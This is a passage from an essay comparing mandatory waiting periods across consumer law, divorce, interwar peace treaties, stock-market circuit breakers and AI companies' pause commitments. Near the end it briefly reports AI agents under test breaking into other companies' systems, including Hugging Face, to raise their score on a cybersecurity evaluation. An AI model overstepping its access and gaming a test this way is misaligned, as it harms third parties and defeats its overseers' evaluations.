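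The European Union's rule handles timing better because buyers of goods online or by telephone generally have 14 days from delivery to withdraw, so they can look at what they have bought first. Since June 19, 2026, online sellers must also provide a prominent withdrawal function, often called a withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The buyer clicks, confirms and receives an acknowledgement showing the date and time. According to tuenews (2026), the function must work without registration or other hurdles, while the right itself stays the same.

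The button therefore reduces inertia and ignorance, but not buyers' attachment to their purchases. If withdrawals rise sharply while the goods and the deadline stay the same, the trouble of cancelling was a major reason so few people withdrew before.

### Telling reflection from obstruction

Divorces may fall after a waiting period is introduced because couples reconsider a rash decision, but also because they miss an appointment, run out of patience or have a spouse who refuses to go ahead. A low number of cancelled purchases is also ambiguous, since buyers may be satisfied or may never have got around to sending the form. Laboratory studies of anger show that a pause can change a decision, but they can't show how often it does so in a marriage.

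Data on repeat applications would help to distinguish between these explanations. If most couples who abandon an application file again within a year or two, the wait mainly postponed their divorces. If few file again, it is more likely that the wait led them to reconsider, although some may have given up on a divorce they still want. Researchers therefore need to ask husbands and wives separately whether they are glad to be married, because a study that interviewed only one spouse might count a marriage as saved when the other feels trapped in it.

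The same questions apply in reverse to people who went through with the divorce. A smaller share of them should regret it if the wait mainly stops impulsive divorces, whereas the share would stay about the same if the wait stops settled and impulsive couples alike. The closest to such a test so far is Wie and Kim's finding that long-separated couples did not respond to the wait. Registries and courts already hold the names and dates needed to count repeat applications, and they could record whether each abandoned application ended because both spouses withdrew it, one did, or neither came back.

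## Waiting agreements between rival states: the Bryan treaties and the League of Nations

No higher authority can make two quarrelling states wait the way a court or registry can make a couple wait for a divorce. Waiting can also put a state at a disadvantage, because its rival may use the time to train soldiers and move guns to the border. A government that expects to be weaker in a year has a reason to fight now, even if none of its ministers is angry.

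William Jennings Bryan, who became American secretary of state in March 1913, believed governments would agree to wait before going to war. That April he put a plan to every country with an embassy or legation in Washington.

### A year's inquiry before war

El Salvador signed the first Bryan treaty with the United States on August 7, 1913. Bryan's newspaper, The Commoner, printed the text in *Peace Treaty Number One* (1913). The two countries had to refer every dispute that diplomacy failed to settle to a commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments chose the fifth member together. The commission had a year from the start of its investigation to report, and neither country could declare war or begin hostilities until it did. After the report, both countries were free to act as they chose, including by going to war.

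Bryan left them this freedom on purpose. Arbitration treaties bound governments to obey the result, so governments usually exempted disputes about their honour, independence or vital interests, the ones most likely to cause a war. An inquiry could cover every kind of dispute because governments didn't have to accept its report. In The Commoner's *Progress of the Peace Treaties* (1914), Bryan said that an inquiry would give passion time to subside and help separate questions of fact from questions of honour.

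Bryan saw that angry governments would not ask for a delay. Nebraska Newspapers (1919) restates his plan: "It is difficult for a nation to say 'investigate' when it is angry." Most of the treaties therefore let the commission offer its services without an invitation. According to The Commoner's *The Twenty Peace Treaties*, Chile's treaty did not, but it allowed six more months for new negotiations after the commission's report.

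Bryan signed thirty treaties, of which the Senate approved 29 and the president proclaimed 20, according to Forgotten Books' reprint of *Treaties for the Advancement of Peace*, a collection that James Brown Scott published in 1920. When reporters asked the State Department about one of the treaties' commissions in 1955, a press officer replied, "Never heard of it." The department then found at least 32 valid treaties in its files, according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Discovery Made in U.S. Archives*. The larger number may include later agreements of the same type. No government had ever invoked any of the treaties, and the American-Swedish commission had never met.

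There is no evidence that a Bryan treaty stopped a war. Most of the signatories were unlikely to fight the United States anyway. Even an admiring comment in a law journal, *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan*, called war with the Netherlands "unthinkable", though it expressed hope that the Dutch treaty would set an example for countries more likely to fight. Germany and Austria-Hungary accepted the plan in principle but never signed. During the First World War, the United States had treaties with Britain, France and Russia, as *The Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties* pointed out in 1915, but none with their enemies.

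After a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania on May 7, 1915, killing more than a hundred Americans, Bryan wanted to offer Germany the same year of inquiry. President Woodrow Wilson refused, and Bryan resigned. The United States still waited 23 months, much longer than Bryan had asked, before declaring war on April 6, 1917. Tempers cooled after Germany restricted its submarines, but a new quarrel began when it lifted the restrictions in February 1917 and started sinking American ships.

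The United States finally used one of the treaties on January 12, 1989, when it invoked its treaty with Chile, in force since 1916, over a car bombing in Washington. The bomb had killed Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile and former ambassador, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt on September 21, 1976. Agents of Chile's military government had planned the attack, but that government denied responsibility and refused to pay compensation. Chile's new democratic government agreed in 1990 to pay without admitting liability. The United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) records that the two governments asked the commission to decide only the amount, which it set at $2,611,892 on January 11, 1992.

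Nobody expected Chile and the United States to go to war over the murders, so the treaty's ban on fighting played no part. But the treaty gave the two governments a ready-made commission. Bryan had hoped to separate the facts of a dispute from questions of honour, and here the governments dealt with compensation separately from both. Leaving liability aside made it easier for Chile to pay.

### Who gains from waiting

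Bryan knew that a rival could use the year-long inquiry to arm. Article IV of the treaty with El Salvador barred both countries from increasing their "military or naval programs" during the inquiry. He said he included the ban because he thought governments might otherwise object to such a long delay.

An example shows why such a ban can matter. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, and the winner would take the whole territory. State A has a 60% chance of winning today, but B is arming faster, and in a year A's chance will be only 40%. An inquiry has a probability q of leading them to split the territory, which would give each 50. If it fails, they fight.

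| | A fights now | A waits | B fights now | B waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both may arm | 40 | 20 + 30q | 20 | 40 + 10q |
| Both freeze their forces | 40 | 40 + 10q | 20 | 20 + 30q |

Without a freeze, A should wait only if the inquiry has more than a two-thirds chance of success, while B should welcome the delay even if the inquiry is certain to fail. With a freeze, both do better by waiting as long as the inquiry has any chance of success. The same reasoning applies to other rivals who fear falling behind, including companies racing to build AI. But a freeze reassures A only if A can check that B is obeying it. If A suspects that B is arming in secret, A faces the same choice as it would without a freeze.

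Most governments did not want a ban on expanding military programs during the waiting period. The first five treaties, all with small Central American countries, included one, but the Netherlands left it out of the sixth, and of the later treaties only Persia's included it. None of the six countries that accepted the ban could have caught up with the United States in a year. A country that felt threatened by a third power could also release both sides from the ban by saying so in a confidential note, and almost any European government could have sent such a note in 1914. Nor did a ban on larger "programs" clearly stop a government from calling up reservists it already had.

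Later agreements dealt with mobilisation more directly. In 1923 sixteen American states signed the Gondra Treaty, which barred them from mobilising against each other while a commission investigated. A 1929 convention (Office of the Historian, *Treaty Series No. 780*) extended the ban to the period after the commission reported, when governments had up to six months to answer its proposals. Paraguay had signed the Gondra Treaty but Bolivia had not, and the two fought a war from 1932 to 1935. In Europe, the Geneva Protocol of 1924 would have forbidden League members to mobilise or build up their forces during a dispute. It failed in 1925 when Britain withdrew its support, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*.

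### The League's three months

The crisis of July 1914 had persuaded many people that governments needed to slow down. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on June 28. On July 23 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum and gave it 48 hours to reply. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference on July 26, but Germany turned it down. Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28, and by August 4, twelve days after the ultimatum, Russia, Germany, France and Britain were at war too.

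Article 12 of UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* was a response to this kind of speed. Members had to submit any dispute that might lead to a rupture to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, which was made up of the great powers and a few smaller states. They could not go to war until three months after the award or report. The Council had six months to produce its report, so the wait could last nine months. If the rule had applied in 1914, Austria-Hungary could not have lawfully attacked before October 23, even if the Council had reported on July 23, the day of the ultimatum.

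Article 12's three-month wait after the report improved on Bryan's plan in one respect. His treaties lifted the ban on fighting as soon as the report arrived, when the government it criticised might be at its angriest. But Article 12 did not forbid arming or mobilising during the wait, which would have been a serious weakness in 1914. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia had finished mobilising. Once Russia began to call up its army, German generals regarded each day of waiting as a loss. They would hardly have accepted a three-month wait unless Russia stopped mobilising.

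Some leaders in 1914 were acting deliberately. Austria-Hungary had spent nearly four weeks preparing its ultimatum and had a promise of German support. A compulsory delay would have given Grey time to arrange his conference, but it might not have changed minds in Vienna.

### Greece and Bulgaria, October 1925

On October 19, 1925, Greek and Bulgarian border guards began shooting at each other near the Bulgarian town of Petrich, and a Greek captain died. New Histories (2011) repeats a popular story that the shooting started when a Greek soldier chased his dog across the border. That account dates the shooting to October 22, but BTA's *Border Incident Near Petrich Leads to Greek Incursion Into Bulgarian Territory* includes an October 21 news report that Athens had already ordered a division to advance.

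*The Greek-Bulgarian crisis of 1925*, from the Foundation of the Hellenic World, calls Greece's dictator, General Theodoros Pangalos, "impulsive" and says he thought the clash was part of a larger plan to invade. Greek troops crossed the border on October 22. The peace treaty of 1919 had reduced Bulgaria's army to a small force. Bulgaria appealed to the League and said it had told its soldiers not to resist.

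Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and acting president of the Council, acted before it met. Time's *Greece War Averted* reported that he promptly reminded both governments that League members were bound not to go to war. By the usual account, his telegram of October 23 reached Athens just in time to stop an assault on Petrich the next morning.

The Council met in Paris on October 26. It set a deadline for the fighting to end and sent officers to find out what was happening (Papers Past, *League in Action*). Another report in Papers Past mentions a threat of "drastic action" if firing resumed. The next day the Greek delegate said his government was trying to reach an agreement. Briand called this unsatisfactory and demanded immediate withdrawal (Papers Past, *League's Terms*). Allied military attachés confirmed that the last Greek troops had left by midnight on October 28 (Papers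 Past, *Peace in the Balkans*). A League commission later blamed Greece for the invasion, and Greece paid Bulgaria about £45,000 in compensation.

This result was impressive, but it did not fully test the three-month rule, because Greece invaded before anyone held an inquiry. The Council stopped the fighting and started the waiting period only after the invasion.

### Italy and Ethiopia, 1934–1936

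On December 5, 1934, Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at Wal Wal, an oasis that Italy had occupied inside Ethiopia. Ethiopia protested the next day. Italy demanded an apology on December 8 and compensation on December 11, according to *Failure of the League*. Ethiopia asked for arbitration, and Italy eventually agreed. The five arbitrators, two of them Italian, issued their ruling on September 3, 1935 (ICCA's *Incident de Walwal (Italie contre Éthiopie)* (1935)). They held neither government responsible for the clash.

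Article 12 of the League Covenant barred Italy from going to war over its dispute with Ethiopia until December 3, 1935, but Italy invaded on October 3. The League met two days later and, according to TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, ruled six days after that, by 50 votes to one with three abstentions, that Italy had broken the Covenant. Members had already stopped selling Italy arms, and on November 18 they stopped buying Italian goods and cut off loans and the sale of some materials. But they kept supplying oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italian forces took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League dropped the sanctions in July.

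Italy invaded two months earlier than the rule allowed, but this probably made little difference to the outcome. Ten months had passed between the clash at Wal Wal and the invasion, which is longer than the maximum wait under Article 12. Benito Mussolini had ordered preparations for the conquest of Ethiopia in December 1934, within weeks of the clash. He needed time to ship an army to East Africa, and his generals wanted to attack after the summer rains. The arbitration let Italy be seen taking part in a peaceful process while it prepared to invade.

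### Why Greece stopped and Italy did not

| | Greece, 1925 | Italy, 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| From first clash to invasion | 3 days | 10 months |
| Motive | Alarm and anger over a border incident | A settled plan of conquest |
| Strength of the invader | Small state, exposed to naval pressure | Great power with a seat on the Council |
| Effect of delay on the invader's chances | Little | Large improvement |
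| Penalty | Threat of action, then compensation | Partial trade sanctions for eight months |
| Result | Withdrawal six days after the invasion | Conquest in seven months |

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but an incident in 1923 helps a little. After gunmen killed an Italian general on Greek soil, Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu within four days. If the suddenness of a quarrel were enough for the League to succeed, it should have succeeded here. Instead, the Italians left only after the great powers made Greece pay Italy. New Histories argues that Greece took this as a precedent when it sent its own demands to Bulgaria two years later. The comparison is imperfect, because some historians believe Mussolini had wanted Corfu all along, but it suggests that the invader's strength mattered a great deal.

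The stronger states were also unusually united in October 1925. France, Britain, Germany and Italy had just agreed the Locarno treaties, which guaranteed Germany's western borders. The Japanese delegate, Count Ishii, gave the mood after Locarno much of the credit for the settlement. In 1935, Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Hitler, so they were reluctant to cut off its oil. In December their foreign ministers secretly drew up a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. He may have been exaggerating, since the United States was outside the League and could have kept selling oil to Italy.

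Still, it was much easier to make Greece stop. Pangalos had sent troops partly because he feared an invasion, and the Bulgarians' order not to resist was good evidence that none was coming. The attachés could then tell each side whether the other had kept its word. Greece gave up very little by withdrawing, because Bulgaria could not grow stronger during the inquiry. No inquiry was likely to end the two countries' long-standing hostility over Macedonia, but the Council only had to deal with that week's alarm.

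Italy was visibly preparing for war while Ethiopia waited, but no stronger state was willing to act. Anyone could count the Italian troopships in the Suez Canal, and Emperor Haile Selassie ordered his forces to stay thirty kilometres back from the border to avoid another incident.

A ban on military preparation could have helped Ethiopia if members had enforced it in the spring of 1935, when most of Italy's army was still at home. Instead, Britain stopped licensing arms exports to both countries in July 1935. Italy made its own weapons, but Ethiopia had to import nearly all of its modern ones, so the embargo weakened only Ethiopia, which was keeping to the rules.

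## Trading halts in markets run by machines

Traders cannot ignore a trading halt the way Italy could ignore the League's waiting period, because the exchange's computers stop matching buyers with sellers. If every exchange stops together, waiting puts no trader at a disadvantage. Computer programs place most of the orders on large stock exchanges. They have no anger or fear that could fade during a pause, so if a halt helps when programs are trading, it must help in some other way.

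### Ways to stop or slow trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after share prices fell by more than 20% in a single day the previous October. The current rules appear in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

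Other rules apply to one share at a time. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes limits the SEC approved in 2012, which prevent shares in large companies from trading more than 5% above or below their recent price, measured over the previous five minutes. The limit for most other shares is 10%. If the price stays at the limit, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This can contain a mistake in one company's shares without closing the whole market.

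A few exchanges instead delay every order by a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to notice but long enough to affect trading by computers.

### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated and published their findings in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500.

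- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- **2:41 to 2:45:27.** The E-mini's price fell by more than 5%.
- **2:45:28.** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
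- **3:08.** The E-mini was back near its level before the plunge.

The fund's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. But volume could be high even when there were few willing buyers. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but bought a net total of only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

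The exchange's computer paused trading because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. The computer was programmed to pause trading if a chain of these orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the computer carried out none of them. It then held an auction to find a new starting price.

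The pause gave other people and programs time to send in buy orders before the next sale went through. It did not slow the fund's program, which sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. High-frequency traders had not panicked before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the buy orders and leading to the recovery. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause, but the timing suggests that the pause probably had some effect.

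Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far. Stopping was prudent for each firm, since it gave staff time to check what was happening. But unlike a halt by an exchange, which stops buyers and sellers together, these pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

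### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a software error at Knight Capital did great damage because nothing inside the firm stopped it automatically (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of American share trading, was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the missed server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of that function that checked whether an order was complete.

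When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept resending them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees noticed large positions building up. They had no procedure for disconnecting the system, so technicians looked for the fault while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same error on those too.

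The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, built up at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within a second. Because the account held positions from several sources, such a stop might also have interrupted legitimate trading on other days, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the error in under two minutes.

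The exchanges' own halts helped a little. According to Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the new circuit breakers for individual stocks had limited the damage. But a firm can ruin itself without moving prices enough to trigger a halt. The SEC found only 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight did most of the trading.

### China's four days

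China introduced market-wide trading halts on January 4, 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and the market closed for the day if the index moved by 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

The rule halted trading on its first day. CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1:13 p.m. When trading resumed, prices plunged again, and the market closed for the day within minutes. On January 7 it closed after 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). Including the 15-minute halt, the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

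A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*, said that the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. He was probably right on both points. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices also kept falling after the suspension, and the Shanghai index lost about 23% over the month. But *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the two days of halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

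Analysts complained that the triggers were too low and too close together. American exchanges had a similar experience on October 27, 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% set off a half-hour halt. Within 25 minutes of reopening, the market was down about 7% in total, which ended trading for the day. The exchanges raised their thresholds the next year.

### How a halt can pull prices towards it

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, because they cannot sell during it. Their selling brings the halt closer, which is known as the magnet effect.

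Suppose shares worth 100 would be worth 4 less to their owners during a halt, because the owners could not sell if bad news arrived. Far from the threshold, a fall of 1 might raise the chance of a halt by 2 percentage points, which lowers the value of the shares by another 0.08. That further fall raises the chance again, and so on, but the total fall is only about 1.1. Close to the threshold, a fall of 1 might raise the chance by 15 points, which lowers the value by another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. The same bad news therefore lowers the value more than twice as much close to the threshold, even though the companies are no different.

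Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) analyze this with a full market model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In the basic version, two groups of investors trade one stock and a safe bond, and they disagree about the stock's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the stock. Both groups know the threshold that triggers a halt, and they know they can't adjust their holdings once trading stops. A loan that is safe while the borrower can sell becomes dangerous when he can't, so the optimists have to sell shares before the halt to pay off their debts. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a lower price.

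Chen and colleagues compare this market with an otherwise identical one that never halts and find that the circuit breaker generally lowers prices. As prices approach the threshold, they become more volatile, sharp falls become more likely and trading increases, even though nobody in the model panics. A halt can help investors if most trading is misguided speculation, but it hurts them if they mainly trade to share risks.

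The researchers then looked at E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility rose as the distance shrank, and rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. Large falls make markets volatile anyway, so the rise alone is weak evidence for the model. The faster rise near the threshold is stronger evidence, although the market has seldom come that close.

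Some evidence from China is harder to explain by ordinary panic. Chinese shares also have individual price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that hit their upper limits while the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of those limits became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Buyers apparently hurried too, since a halt would have kept them from trading.

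### March 2020 and after

The 7% threshold stopped American trading four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose, then fell again | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Rose a little, then fell again | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late | Down 12% |
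| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rose | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, though the index never reached the 13% threshold. These further losses don't mean the halts failed, because investors were learning that much of the economy would close, and no pause could change that.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run the halts, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms, but independent evidence weakly supports its conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) found that prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive just after markets reopened. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen furthest, so Li and Yao judged that the halts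 helped on balance. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as it neared the threshold, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

The halt on March 16 began one second after the opening, before most of the index's stocks had started trading. E-mini futures had already fallen 5% overnight, their limit at the time, so traders could not see how much further prices would have fallen. CME later widened the limit to 7%. It also lets futures resume trading five minutes before shares after a halt, so that there is a price to guide the reopening.

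A market can come close to a threshold without triggering a halt. On April 4, 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 6.0% and trading continued.

South Korea has had far more halts. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called the one on July 29, 2026 the eighth of the year, and The Korea Times had counted five by June 26. Under the system described in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), a fall of 8% in the main index stops trading for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows. Before a halt, a measure called a sidecar can briefly restrict only program trading.

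On July 28 the Korean exchange used both. The index opened 5.3% down, the sidecar took effect, and by 10:16 a.m. the fall had reached 8%. The next day the index fell another 8%, and the exchange halted trading again. Restricting program trading evidently did not stop the selling, perhaps because much of it came from people who had changed their minds about what chipmakers were worth. One can't say whether the halts helped without knowing how far prices would have fallen otherwise, but a 20-minute halt does not remove a lasting reason to sell.

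### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending it through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. The delay is meant to protect customers whose orders follow the market price. When the price changes on another exchange, IEX's computer has to update these orders. Without the delay, a very fast trader could buy at the old price before the update.

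Suppose the trader's order would reach IEX 200 microseconds after the price changes elsewhere, and IEX needs 300 microseconds to update its own price. The order would then arrive 100 microseconds before the update and trade at the old price. A 350-microsecond delay means it arrives after 550 microseconds instead, and trades at the new price. This works only because IEX does not delay its own updates. If it delayed both equally, the order would still arrive 100 microseconds before the update.

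Critics feared that slower quotes on one exchange would make prices less reliable everywhere. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), SEC economist Edwin Hu studied IEX's 2016 change from a private trading venue to a full exchange. He found no such harm, and some measures improved. However, IEX already had the delay before the change, so his comparison mainly shows the effect of requiring other firms to take its delayed quotes into account.

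A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, had worse results with a delay of one to three milliseconds. Traders posting certain kinds of quotes could skip it, which gave them time to withdraw a quote when they saw a large order arriving elsewhere. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market. IEX's delay also had an exemption, but it protected slower customers, while TSX Alpha's helped fast traders avoid trading with them.

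### Setting the length and the trigger

A trading pause has to last long enough for whoever is meant to respond to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. Its length has little to do with the half-life of a passion, which determined the wait in the earlier illustration.

| Device | Length | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | The exchange's own computer |
| E-mini pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | Trading programs and people already watching |
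| Pause in a single share | 5 minutes | Traders checking for news or a mistake |
| US market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Investors and their brokers |

A five-second halt was enough for the E-mini because willing buyers were already at their screens or had programs ready. It would not have helped Knight's technicians, who had not found the fault after half an hour. When nobody can predict how long a diagnosis will take, it is safer for the system to stay off until a person restarts it. The same applies to AI agents that act faster than their supervisors. A whole market can't stay closed indefinitely, because a longer halt leaves more people stuck with shares they need to sell, and the prospect of being stuck makes them rush to sell before the halt begins.

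Couples in South Korea and China similarly rushed to file for divorce before a waiting period began. When people see a restriction coming, some act early to avoid it. One remedy is to set the threshold well beyond ordinary movements. A 7% threshold is seven times the typical daily movement in a market that moves by 1% a day, but a 5% threshold is only twice the typical movement in one that moves by 2.5%. Chen told Vereckey that China's threshold should have been wider than that of the United States, not narrower, because its market is more volatile.

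Another remedy is to trigger halts by something other than the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility draws prices toward its trigger point less than one triggered by a price level. The E-mini's pause in 2010 was similar, because it depended on a chain of stop orders that other traders could not easily see.

Simple thresholds let everyone check whether the exchange followed its rule. However, Winkelmann (2025) finds that E-mini prices tend to overshoot when news sets off a halt, apparently because traders treat the halt as further news. Halts would be harder to anticipate if an official judged whether the market was malfunctioning, but in 2010 the official would have had only seconds to decide.

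## AI developers' promises to pause and the rules for changing them

Nobody can stop all frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) at once, as an exchange can stop all traders in its market. A company that pauses therefore has to expect its rivals to carry on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nevertheless promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals carried on.

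### Excitement, alarm and rivalry

Engineers who have just seen a model do something new are eager to release it, and a rival's announcement can frighten managers into bringing a launch forward. The eagerness and the fear may both pass within weeks, so a fixed interval between the last safety test and the release would give people time to reconsider.

Alarm can also make a company more careful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins at about the same time. *Gambling with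 our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring.

Competition between AI developers lasts longer than alarm about safety. Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Huamani's headline, resigned from Anthropic that September and accused it and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

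A company in that position has as much reason to hurry next year as it has today, and on Elster's account, delay does little against a standing interest like this. Setting a higher threshold may work better, or letting someone without that interest decide. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because managers who believe they are more careful than their rivals will think they have a duty to keep up, and a waiting period won't change that belief.

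### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made its promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

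The promise depended on tests, which Anthropic would run whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the compute at which the danger began. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would first give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, find nothing and test again at 396, getting the warning late but before the model reached 600.

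Anthropic promised to stop training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was sensible because a company that runs out of money during a pause will end it early.

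The rules for changing the policy were much weaker than the policy. The board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. No supermajority, waiting period or outsider's consent was required. In a text for the British AI safety summit, Anthropic described the policy as a "formal directive of its board", and a board can withdraw its own directives. The promise therefore bound Anthropic's managers more than its board, which could set it aside much as the French assembly set aside its three-day rule.

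Under an emergency clause, Anthropic might also loosen its restrictions substantially in consultation with governments if, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe with AI. Ordinary commercial competition did not count as an emergency.

### Eight revisions in less than three years

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, according to the policy's changelog.

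| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three, and no fixed sixfold margin |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level |
| May 2025 | Security at level 3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of rivals |
| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and new powers for the trust |
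| July 2026 | A narrower definition of AI that dramatically speeds up AI research |

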